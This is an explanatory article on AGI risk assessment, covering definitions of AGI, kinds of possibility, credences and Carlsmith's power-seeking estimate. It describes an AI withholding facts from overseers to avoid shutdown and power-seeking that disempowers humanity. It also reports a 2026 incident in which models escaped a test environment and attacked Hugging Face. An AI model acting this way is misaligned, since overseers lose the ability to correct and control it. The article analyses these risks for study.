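# Belief that AGI is possible and the assessment of its risks

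## What "possible" means, and three claims that are often confused

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) reports that Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and that Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Some researchers think that AGI would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Others reply that AGI is impossible, or so remote that nobody can say anything useful about its dangers. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what "possible" means, and on whether a person has to believe in a danger before assessing it.

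In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked fellows of a leading AI association when they expected superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Most chose "in more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never", according to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a page by the research group AI Impacts. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts believed AI to be a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the argument for concern had never depended on a breakthrough being near. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had said so in *Superintelligence*, the book Etzioni was criticizing. They added that Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in the survey and was still worried. Etzioni responded that scientists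 should assess statements about AI risk with data.

### Definitions of AGI

By some definitions, AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that it had arrived, because large language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general though barely articulate.

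The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records), uses a much stricter definition. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts a commercial system as AGI only if, in every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Someone who says "AGI won't happen" is wrong by Agüera y Arcas's standard, because AGI has already arrived, but by the institute's standard is making a forecast that conflicts with that of its median expert, who expects AGI around 2050, if it comes at all.

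Other definitions lie between these. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten domains, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% on its scale and GPT-5 scored 57%. AI Impacts surveys researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for an easier standard, machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), therefore treats AGI as a family of related concepts.

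The definition of AGI affects how dangerous people expect it to be as well as when they expect it to arrive, so two people who both "suppose AGI" may have different systems in mind. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system could meet an economic definition of AGI and still lack the autonomous pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers.

People often talk about AGI without defining it. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society observes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither named a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term is vague and that its definitions mostly suit the people who are trying to build AGI or raise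 money for it. If they are right, "AGI is possible" is neither true nor false until someone defines AGI, which is a good reason to demand a definition. We can still assess risk without one by asking what would follow from a system that did a stated list of things.

### Kinds of possibility

"Impossible" is ambiguous too. Something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. A married bachelor is logically impossible because "bachelor" means an unmarried man. Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and they do not allow travel faster than light. Something is technically possible if engineers can also build it with existing technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives the example of getting from London to New York in less than an hour, which no one can do because planes that fast do not exist yet. Practical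 possibility also depends on cost and time. An airline might learn how to build such a plane and still be unable to sell affordable seats on it by 2030.

Objections to AGI deny different kinds of possibility on this list. A philosopher who argues that no machine could ever think denies that AGI is physically, or even logically, possible. An engineer who says nobody knows how to build AGI denies only that it is technically possible at present. The Forecasting Research Institute makes practical possibility part of its definition of AGI by including a cost limit. Under that definition, a machine that outperformed every professional at six times the price would not count as AGI, although it might be about as dangerous as one that met the limit.

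A claim is epistemically possible for someone if that person's information does not rule it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives the example of a detective for whom every suspect might be guilty until the evidence eliminates them one by one. Epistemic possibility varies from person to person and from day to day, unlike the laws of physics. A claim can also be epistemically possible but impossible in another sense. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For someone who has seen neither a proof nor a refutation, it might be true or it might be false. But mathematical truths hold necessarily, so one of those options is mathematically impossible, and the person cannot tell which.

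AGI could be like that, since some undiscovered fact about minds or matter may make it physically impossible. Until somebody establishes that fact, AGI remains epistemically possible, and people deciding what to prepare for can rely only on epistemic possibility. Dafoe and Russell recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The laws of physics were the same on both days. This is a single case chosen to make the point, and many technologies that experts dismissed never arrived. But it does show that an expert's claim that something is impossible may be weak evidence when it is based only on the expert not seeing a way to do it.

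### Belief, supposition and two kinds of risk

Few people are certain either way about AGI, so it helps to speak of credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in AGI this century is 0.05 thinks it unlikely but has not ruled it out.

To suppose something is to take it as given for the sake of an argument and ask what would follow, however likely one thinks it is. Nuclear engineers who work out the course of a meltdown suppose that the cooling has failed, even when they are confident that it will not fail.

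A skeptic did the same with AGI in the *Interview with cvgig* (2022), recorded in March 2022 as part of Vael Gates's series of 97 *Interviews* with AI researchers. The skeptic, a computational neuroscientist, told Gates that current approaches were very unlikely to produce a general AI and that it was at least 50 years away. Gates then asked the neuroscientist to imagine an AI capable of running a company, and to say whether it would do what its designers intended. The neuroscientist readily answered the question and expected serious problems. Belief did matter to whether the neuroscientist would act on such risks. Before taking up work on preventing them, the neuroscientist would have wanted to see the field heading toward existential risk within a few years, or strong evidence that generally intelligent systems were near.

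Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe if someone builds AGI. Overall risk is the probability of catastrophe from AGI, taking into account the chance that nobody ever builds it. Someone who is almost sure that AGI will never be built can consistently think that the conditional risk is high and the overall risk is tiny. The popular abbreviation "p(doom)", for the probability of an AI catastrophe, is ambiguous unless the speaker says which risk they mean.

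### The three claims

Those who would put off the subject of AGI risk may be relying on any of three claims.

- The logical claim: assessing the risk of AGI presupposes believing that AGI is feasible, that is, that people can build it at all.
- The practical claim: assessing the risk presupposes knowing the design, because nobody can analyze the failures of a machine whose workings are unknown.
- The psychological claim: people who disbelieve in AGI do not, as a matter of fact, engage with the question of its dangers.

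Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) come close to making the logical and practical claims together in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*. They argue that the case for a significant p(doom) rests on the expectation that AI companies will soon achieve AGI. They call this expectation baseless because nobody has a precise roadmap or really knows how to achieve AGI. They also see no evidence that AI systems will work it out by themselves, and ask why machines should be able to build something more intelligent than themselves if the people who built them do not know how to. They conclude that any rational estimate of p(doom) should be minuscule.

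Their conclusion about overall risk is itself an assessment by people who do not expect AGI soon, which is already hard to reconcile with the strict form of the logical claim. Hattiangadi and colleagues infer from the lack of a roadmap first that imminent AGI is "highly uncertain" and, a few paragraphs later, that p(doom) is "vanishingly slim". Uncertainty alone does not justify a number close to zero, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the point about machines being no better placed than their makers. An argument against AGI arriving soon also leaves open what happens in later decades, which overall risk has to include.

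The psychological claim is plausible only as a claim about what disbelievers tend to do, because the same article is a counterexample to any version without exceptions. The article examines an incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It argues that the incident does not support the fear that more capable models will destroy humanity. Whether or not that argument is right, the article engages with the question.

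The claims can also fail separately. One researcher may accept that anyone can reason from a supposition, which refutes the logical claim, but never read a paper on AGI safety because the subject seems like fantasy. Another may be sure that AGI is feasible but think its dangers can't be known until there is a design to inspect.

### The alignment problem and instrumental incentives

Several studies of researchers' opinions ask about two arguments for concern. One is the alignment problem, the difficulty of making a capable AI system pursue what its designers intend. Gates explained it to interviewees using the example of an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximize profit, avoid running out of money, exploit nobody and cause no side effects. Engineers would have to turn those wishes into a mathematical objective, which they do not know how to do well, and the system would then optimize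 whatever they had written down. This could happen without the system being malicious or conscious. Dafoe and Russell trace the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. Even specialists disagree about how likely the failure is. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. Gates asked interviewees whether highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended "and this is dangerous". This combines two questions, so a researcher who expects small, harmless failures has to answer no.

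The other argument is that almost any goal gives a system reasons, called instrumental incentives, to avoid shutdown and gain resources. In Gates's example, people must approve the AI executive's larger plans on the basis of a one-page memo. If the memo contains certain facts, they shut the system down, and a system that is off earns no profit. A system that selects its actions by how well they serve the goal will therefore leave those facts out, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. The neuroscientist objected that everything depends on the objective, and that profit would be a ridiculous one to give such a machine, but conceded that simple objectives produce "pathological consequences" in large, complex systems. Hattiangadi and colleagues would object to the vocabulary, since they hold that today's models lack the intentions characteristic of human agents. The argument requires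 a system that plans ahead and compares outcomes, but not one with intentions of that kind.

Only argument can settle the logical claim, because the number of people who accept an inference doesn't affect whether it is valid. The practical claim depends partly on argument and partly on what safety researchers have learned without a finished design, including from the behavior of present systems. Evidence on the psychological claim comes from surveys, interviews and structured debates, which show which beliefs people tend to hold together, and from persuasion experiments, which can show whether changing one belief changes another.

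## Assessing a risk on the supposition that AGI is built

According to the logical claim, nobody can assess the risk of AGI without first believing that AGI is feasible. A short formula shows where belief comes in. For a given date, say 2100,

overall risk = P(AGI by 2100) × P(catastrophe given AGI)

where P means "the probability of". The second factor is the conditional risk. To estimate it, a person supposes that AGI exists and works out what would follow, and nothing in that exercise depends on the size of the first factor. Belief matters only when the person multiplies the two.

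An estimate of the total risk of AI catastrophe must add a term for catastrophes that happen without AGI. This term is the chance that AGI does not arrive by 2100, multiplied by the chance that lesser AI systems cause a catastrophe in that case.

### Two researchers with nearly the same overall risk

The probability that AGI is built cannot exceed the probability that it is feasible, and may be lower because people might decide not to build it. For simplicity, suppose two researchers both expect that someone will build AGI if it proves feasible by 2100. One thinks AGI is very unlikely but would be very dangerous, while the other thinks it is almost inevitable and would be fairly safe.

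| | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 90% |
| Catastrophe given AGI | 40% | 2% |
| Overall risk | 2% | 1.8% |
| Overall risk if AGI became certain | 40% | 2% |
| Fall in overall risk if AGI became one percentage point less likely | 0.4 points | 0.02 points |
| Fall in overall risk if conditional risk fell by one percentage point | 0.05 points | 0.9 points |

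The first researcher would ordinarily be called a disbeliever in AGI, yet assigns it a slightly higher overall risk than the second does. So someone who doesn't believe in AGI can still assess its risk, and can even be more worried about it than a believer.

The two should still want different research. Learning that AGI was coming would multiply the first researcher's estimate of the overall risk by twenty and hardly change the second's. The first therefore has good reason to support early warning, such as tests of whether current methods are approaching general intelligence, and plans to stop development if they are. The second expects AGI regardless of the test results and would rather look for rare ways a mostly safe system could fail. The last row of the table exaggerates the contrast a little, because lowering a 2% risk by one point means halving it, which may be much harder than getting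 from 40% to 39%. A safety method that halved the conditional risk would halve the overall risk for both researchers.

The risk without AGI adds more to the first researcher's total. Critch and Krueger argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that AI could threaten human survival without being AGI, human-level or superintelligent. If both researchers think such a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance in a world where AGI is never built, that risk adds almost half a percentage point to the first researcher's total and 0.05 points to the second's. A skeptic about AGI has more reason than a believer to study the dangers of lesser systems. The stricter the definition of AGI, the more of the danger counts as risk without AGI.

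### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, made a much more detailed estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware", and notes that a system could qualify without being AGI.

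His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and each probability after the first takes the earlier premises as given.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%. This is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, informed by several studies at Open Philanthropy. He can imagine going lower, but a figure below 10% seems to him "weirdly confident".
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%. Many valuable tasks seem to require planning and an understanding of the wider world. The other 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of specialized systems could do the same work.
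3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%. Developers select systems for good behavior that they can measure, without directly controlling the systems' objectives. On the other hand, strong selection against visible power-seeking might go a long way, and ordinary testing should expose many problems before release.
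4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas: 65%. Companies have every reason to avoid such losses, and smaller accidents would probably give some warning. But Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to take the risk and the others to feel pressure to keep up.
5. The power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity: 40%. A trillion-dollar disaster is a long way from that, and people might still get the problem under control.
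6. This will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the first two probabilities gives 52%. The third lowers the product to about 21%, the fourth to 14%, the fifth to 5.4% and the last to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all the premises.

Feasibility is the first of the six factors. The other five multiply to about 8%, which is Carlsmith's estimate of the risk if people can build APS systems and afford to do so. He invites readers with different forecasts of AI progress to substitute their own numbers. A skeptic who put 5% on the first premise and accepted his other five estimates would get an overall risk of 0.4%, while someone who accepted the same five and was certain of the first would get 8%.

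In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence that APS systems will be feasible cannot explain the whole increase, because the product of the six premises is only 8% even if the first is certain. He must also have become more worried about what happens once APS systems are feasible, or about scenarios outside the premises. He had warned from the start that his numbers were unstable. The product ranged from about 1% with optimistic values for each premise to about 40% with pessimistic ones.

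The Alignment Newsletter, which summarizes AI safety research, treats the original 5% as a lower bound because the six premises together add a fair number of assumptions and a catastrophe could happen even if some of them were false.

### Do long chains of premises bias the answer?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, thinks Carlsmith's method produces probabilities that are much too low. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describe what he and others call the multi-stage fallacy. People like to look reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step of an argument a probability near one half. The conclusion of an argument with *n* steps then gets a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the results for three steps (12.5%) and six steps (about 1.6%).

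According to Soares, people who multiply probabilities like this often don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. If the first three stages of a surprising story have happened, they probably have a common cause, and the later stages should become much more likely. Soares's own probabilities for a three-premise version of the argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He got 69% for the six-premise version, and suspected that he had fallen for the fallacy himself.

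Carlsmith had anticipated some of Soares's criticism. His report includes the three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. This is weak evidence against bias because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent across the versions. His better reply was that some predictions do require several separate things to happen. The chance that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be tiny, and a forecaster who refused to multiply would greatly overestimate it. If one cause would make several premises true together, Carlsmith would rather make that cause a premise and estimate its probability directly.

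Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but it is a mistake, as Soares says, to estimate them as though the earlier premises were still in doubt. The number of steps explains little of the gap between 5% and 77%, since Soares gave 69% with the same six premises. Most of the disagreement is about AI itself, including how hard alignment is and whether society would learn from early accidents.

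Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, worries about a different problem with such chains. A single number for a conditional probability hides the uncertainty when the true value might be anything from one in a thousand to one in two. Bates's best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI is 1.6%, and he thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. But wide uncertainty does not by itself lower the average risk. If the factors are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, however uncertain each one is. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs that average, and a small chance of living in a very dangerous world can account for most of it.

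### A credence of exactly zero

None of this works for someone whose credence in AGI is exactly zero. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence in light of evidence, gives the new credence as

P(AGI given evidence) = P(evidence given AGI) × P(AGI) ÷ P(evidence)

Someone who starts with P(AGI) at zero would stay there whatever the evidence, even after watching a machine do every job in the economy. By contrast, a skeptic might start at one in a million and then see an experimental result that is a thousand times more likely if AGI is coming than if it is not. This skeptic's credence would rise to about one in a thousand, and a second, independent result of the same strength would raise it to about one half.

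A credence of zero in AGI also causes a problem for conditional risk. P(catastrophe given AGI) is usually defined as the probability of AGI and catastrophe together, divided by the probability of AGI. If the probability of AGI is zero, this becomes zero divided by zero, which has no value. The logical claim is therefore partly right, since someone who gives AGI no chance cannot assign a conditional risk under this definition. Some philosophers, following Karl Popper, avoid the problem by taking conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. And even someone who gives AGI no chance can suppose that it exists and ask what it would do. Mathematicians often reason from assumptions they are sure are false, as in any proof by contradiction.

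Hardly any skeptic needs to assign a probability of zero. Zero suits contradictions, such as a married bachelor, but someone who thinks AGI is centuries away, unaffordable, or out of reach of language models needs only a low probability. Hattiangadi and colleagues, for example, call p(doom) "vanishingly slim", which is still more than zero. Forecasting zero is also reckless because of how forecasts are often scored. Forecasting competitions often use the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster who assigns zero to an event that then occurs gets an infinite penalty, which no amount of later success can offset.

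### Discounting an argument for impossibility

A skeptic with what looks like a proof that AGI is impossible may feel entitled to zero all the same. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this would be a mistake. They were writing about scientific reports that put the chance of some disaster at almost nothing. Such a report gives the probability of the disaster on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the argument being sound, the probability that readers need is

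P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Similarly, a report that calls a disaster impossible establishes only that its probability is zero if the report's argument is sound, and the overall probability can still be positive.

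The same formula applies if X is the arrival of AGI by 2100 and A is an argument that no computer could ever be generally intelligent. A skeptic who is 95% sure of the argument, and who would put the chance of AGI at 40% without it, should have a credence of 5% of 40%, or 2%. Being 99% sure lowers that to 0.4%, and being 99.9% sure lowers it to 0.04%. With a conditional risk of 10%, even a 0.04% chance of AGI leaves an overall risk of one in 25,000, which is not obviously too small to think about when the risk is to everyone alive.

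A confidence of 99.9% in any one philosophical argument about minds seems hard to justify. Ord and colleagues collect mistakes from fields with well-tested theories and strong reasons to be careful. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, one of the ingredients. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. One estimate suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. That rate is only a rough guide to philosophical arguments about minds, but no experiments exist to catch errors in such arguments, and philosophers disagree about nearly all of them.

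Particle colliders give a closer parallel. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began running in New York, physicists calculated that the chance of it turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues observe that even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be about 0.3%. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a gap after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. Their corrected version still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw did not mean that the collider was dangerous. A physicist later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, according to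 *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

An estimate of zero can't be too high, so a flawed argument for it can't have overstated the probability, as a flawed argument for an estimate in the middle of the scale could. A skeptic can make a stronger case by finding a second, independent argument. If two independent arguments are each 95% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is only 0.25%, which would cut the skeptic's credence in AGI from 2% to 0.1%. The second argument adds little if both depend on the same assumption, for instance that human thought involves something no computer can reproduce, because they may well fail together.

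The discount moves the skeptic's credence back toward what it would have been without the argument, in proportion to the chance of a flaw. That credence was 40% here but might be 1% for someone else, so the discount does not show that AGI is likely.

### Vast harms with tiny probabilities

Critics worry that if every small probability counts, a big enough harm could justify anything. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger promises the victim an astronomically large reward in return for their wallet. The victim thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that even a minute chance of getting it seems to make handing over the wallet worthwhile. The same reasoning can apply to extinction. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it amounts to an expected loss of 10,000 lives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare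 this reasoning to Pascal's wager on the existence of God, and complain that it makes existential risk everyone's top priority all the time.

The philosopher Huw Price replies in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worry barely applies to AI at present, because the probabilities that people claim are "very far from tiny". His principle is that the bigger a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be to deserve attention. The reply is fair for anyone who puts the overall risk at around 2%, including the first researcher in the table, since people buy insurance against much less likely events. It doesn't answer a skeptic who disputes the claimed probabilities and thinks the true figure is one in a trillion. Such a skeptic has still assessed the risk, and can reasonably ignore it if some probabilities are too small to act on.

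Ord and colleagues faced a similar complaint, that their method would forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answered that no plausible mechanism connects pencils to the end of the world, so *not* dropping one seems just as likely to be disastrous and the two risks cancel out. AGI has at least a proposed mechanism, the instrumental incentives to gain power. A critic who treats AGI like the pencil therefore has to argue against that mechanism.

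### Are the numbers worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor object more fundamentally that estimates of existential risk from AI have no sound basis. Forecasters can justify a probability from past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. They can also calculate one from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but no theory predicts how AI and its governance will develop. That leaves personal judgments, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In one forecasting tournament, participants' estimates differed by a factor of a hundred or more.

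A good track record would not show whose judgment to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%. To be reasonably sure which is better, someone would need about a hundred million forecasts from each using the logarithmic score, or about a trillion using the Brier score, which penalizes the square of the error. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million can therefore have an excellent record for a lifetime. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such forecasts.

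This is a strong argument against treating 5% as a measurement, and Carlsmith would agree, since he asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly" and uses them mainly to show where people disagree. It is a weaker argument for inaction. One reader of the essay commented that uncertainty can count for or against action. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, which is also a probability judgment about the same unprecedented event. Price adds that risk managers always have to rely on rough and contested probabilities when they can't avoid a choice. For example, the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to rely on.

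*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) gives a more pessimistic reason to distrust the estimates. A theoretical model detailed enough to be informative about extinction may be too complex to analyze rigorously, and experiments might require building ever more powerful AI. Existing scientific methods might then be unable to detect the risk of extinction from AI. If so, confidence that the risk is negligible is no better justified than confidence that it is high. The paper suggests splitting the question into smaller ones that simpler models can handle.

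The lack of good estimates does not show that people must believe AGI is possible to assess its risks. Narayanan and Kapoor find the estimates especially weak on what would happen after someone built powerful AI. Believing in AGI would not improve them, because someone certain that AGI would arrive next year would lack the same data and theory. An assessment also doesn't have to produce a number. An engineer can show that a certain design would give a system reasons to resist shutdown, and how to remove those reasons, without estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

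### Which AGI?

The most serious difficulty with the formula is that its two factors are not independent. The multiplication is still valid, but people often estimate the conditional risk once and keep that estimate when their views on feasibility change. The estimate may need to change too, because "AGI" covers many possible machines, and whatever makes AGI feasible also helps determine which of them people build.

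A skeptic might see two routes to AGI by 2100. In the first, developers scale up current methods and get a capable system whose objectives nobody understands. The skeptic gives this route a 1% chance of success and thinks the resulting system would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the second, scientists first work out how intelligence functions and then build a machine they understand. The skeptic gives this route a 4% chance of success and the resulting machine a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The skeptic's credence in AGI by 2100 is then 5% and the overall risk of catastrophe is 0.5%, so the conditional risk, if AGI is built, is 10%.

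Now new results persuade the skeptic that scaling has a 46% chance of success, while the other route stays at 4%. The skeptic's credence in AGI rises to 50%. Because scaling now accounts for nearly all of that credence, the conditional risk also rises, from 10% to 28%. The overall risk is therefore 14%, rather than the 5% it would be if the conditional risk had stayed the same. If the new results had favored the other route, the conditional risk would have fallen. Similarly, if the two researchers in the table learned that AGI was certain to arrive, they would also learn something about what kind it would be, so 40% and 2% might no longer be the right figures.

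Timing works in a similar way. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070, so for him evidence of slow progress lowers both factors. Carlsmith doubts that everything is correlated like this. The inherent difficulty of alignment seems to him largely unrelated to when AGI arrives, although a later arrival leaves more time to work on it.

Soares admits that some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith may arise because he was thinking of systems capable of long and deep chains of reasoning, while Carlsmith was thinking of APS systems. Estimates also differ in which catastrophes they count. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe related to AGI at about 12%, and half of that comes from routes other than people losing control of the AI. Carlsmith's estimate leaves those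 routes out. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that forecasters rarely specify how much safety work they are assuming. Companies want products that follow instructions, so there is no obvious baseline of AI development without safety work.

A usable version of the question has to describe what the system can do, whether it makes its own plans, how its developers gave it its objectives, and how much control people keep over it. Carlsmith's definition of APS systems covers some of this without specifying a design. Someone who doubts that AGI is possible can answer such a question as well as someone who believes it is.

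A description of the supposed AGI should also take into account the skeptic's reasons for doubt. Suppose someone thinks AGI is infeasible because machines will never be able to plan far ahead. If AGI is built anyway, that reason was probably wrong, so the skeptic should assess the risk from a machine that plans well. Other reasons for doubt may have no bearing on the danger. A skeptic may think machines can never be conscious, for example, but a system might outmaneuver people without being conscious.

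## Arguments that AGI cannot be built, and whether they would remove the danger

An argument that AGI is impossible is reassuring only if it rules out machines having the abilities that would make AGI dangerous, such as planning, hacking and scientific research. An argument that no machine could be conscious, or think the way people do, rules this out only if those abilities require consciousness or human-like thought.

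### Two arguments that AGI is possible

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that machines at least as intelligent as an average human are feasible, measuring intelligence purely by behavior. His first argument relies on brain emulation, the simulation of the brain's internal processes in enough detail to roughly reproduce a person's behavior. The argument has three premises.

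1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body appears to be one.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine "before long", which Chalmers takes to mean within centuries. Computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and therefore any machine made of them.
3. If people emulate the brain, there will be human-level AI. This is close to true by definition, because the emulation would behave like a person.

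It follows that human-level AI will exist within centuries, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

Someone could reject the first premise by holding that the mind is not physical and that it affects the brain in ways no machine could copy. Chalmers is sympathetic to some views of consciousness as nonphysical. He sees little evidence for one this strong, but does not consider the matter settled. The second premise seems easier to dispute. Simulating every particle in a brain would take far more computing power than anyone is likely to have. The timescale therefore depends on a coarser simulation being good enough, perhaps one of neurons and their connections, and nobody knows whether it would be.

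Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do it, people can too. Unlike evolution, engineers can plan, and they have a working example to study. The usual objection is that evolution may have been extremely lucky. Intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely that happens, so we can learn little from the human case about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same problem in the safety argument for the particle collider. But the need for luck would only make intelligence hard to produce, not impossible, since human brains prove that general intelligence is physically possible.

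Neither argument shows that AGI is near. Chalmers acknowledged that every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over one half. Emulation alone would not produce a machine more intelligent than people, because improving an emulation only makes it a more accurate copy of a brain. It might still produce many copies that think much faster than the original.

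Critics have disputed each of the three premises of the emulation argument. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that people are more than machines, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer can emulate human thought, and John Searle argued that an emulation would have no mind.

### Searle and Floridi on machines that do not understand

In a 1990 article for Scientific American, Searle imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book. People outside hand in symbols, and he follows the rules to hand others back. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are questions and the ones going out are answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, since it handles symbols without access to what they mean. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

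The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes a narrow and a broad conclusion that Searle drew from this thought experiment. The narrow one is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but does not make it understand. The broad one is that human minds are not computational systems and must result from biological processes. A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rule book and baskets might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rule book and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Philosophers still disagree about who is right, but this hardly matters for the question of danger, because the thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are perfect.

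In 2014, Searle used the argument to dismiss the worry in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that advanced AI might destroy humanity. He wrote that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so there was no real danger of their rising up by themselves. He granted that it doesn't matter whether a computer is conscious if it can fly planes or win at chess, but argued that a malicious superintelligence would need real malice, which requires consciousness. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) replied that Searle was wrong because the danger lies in what a machine does.

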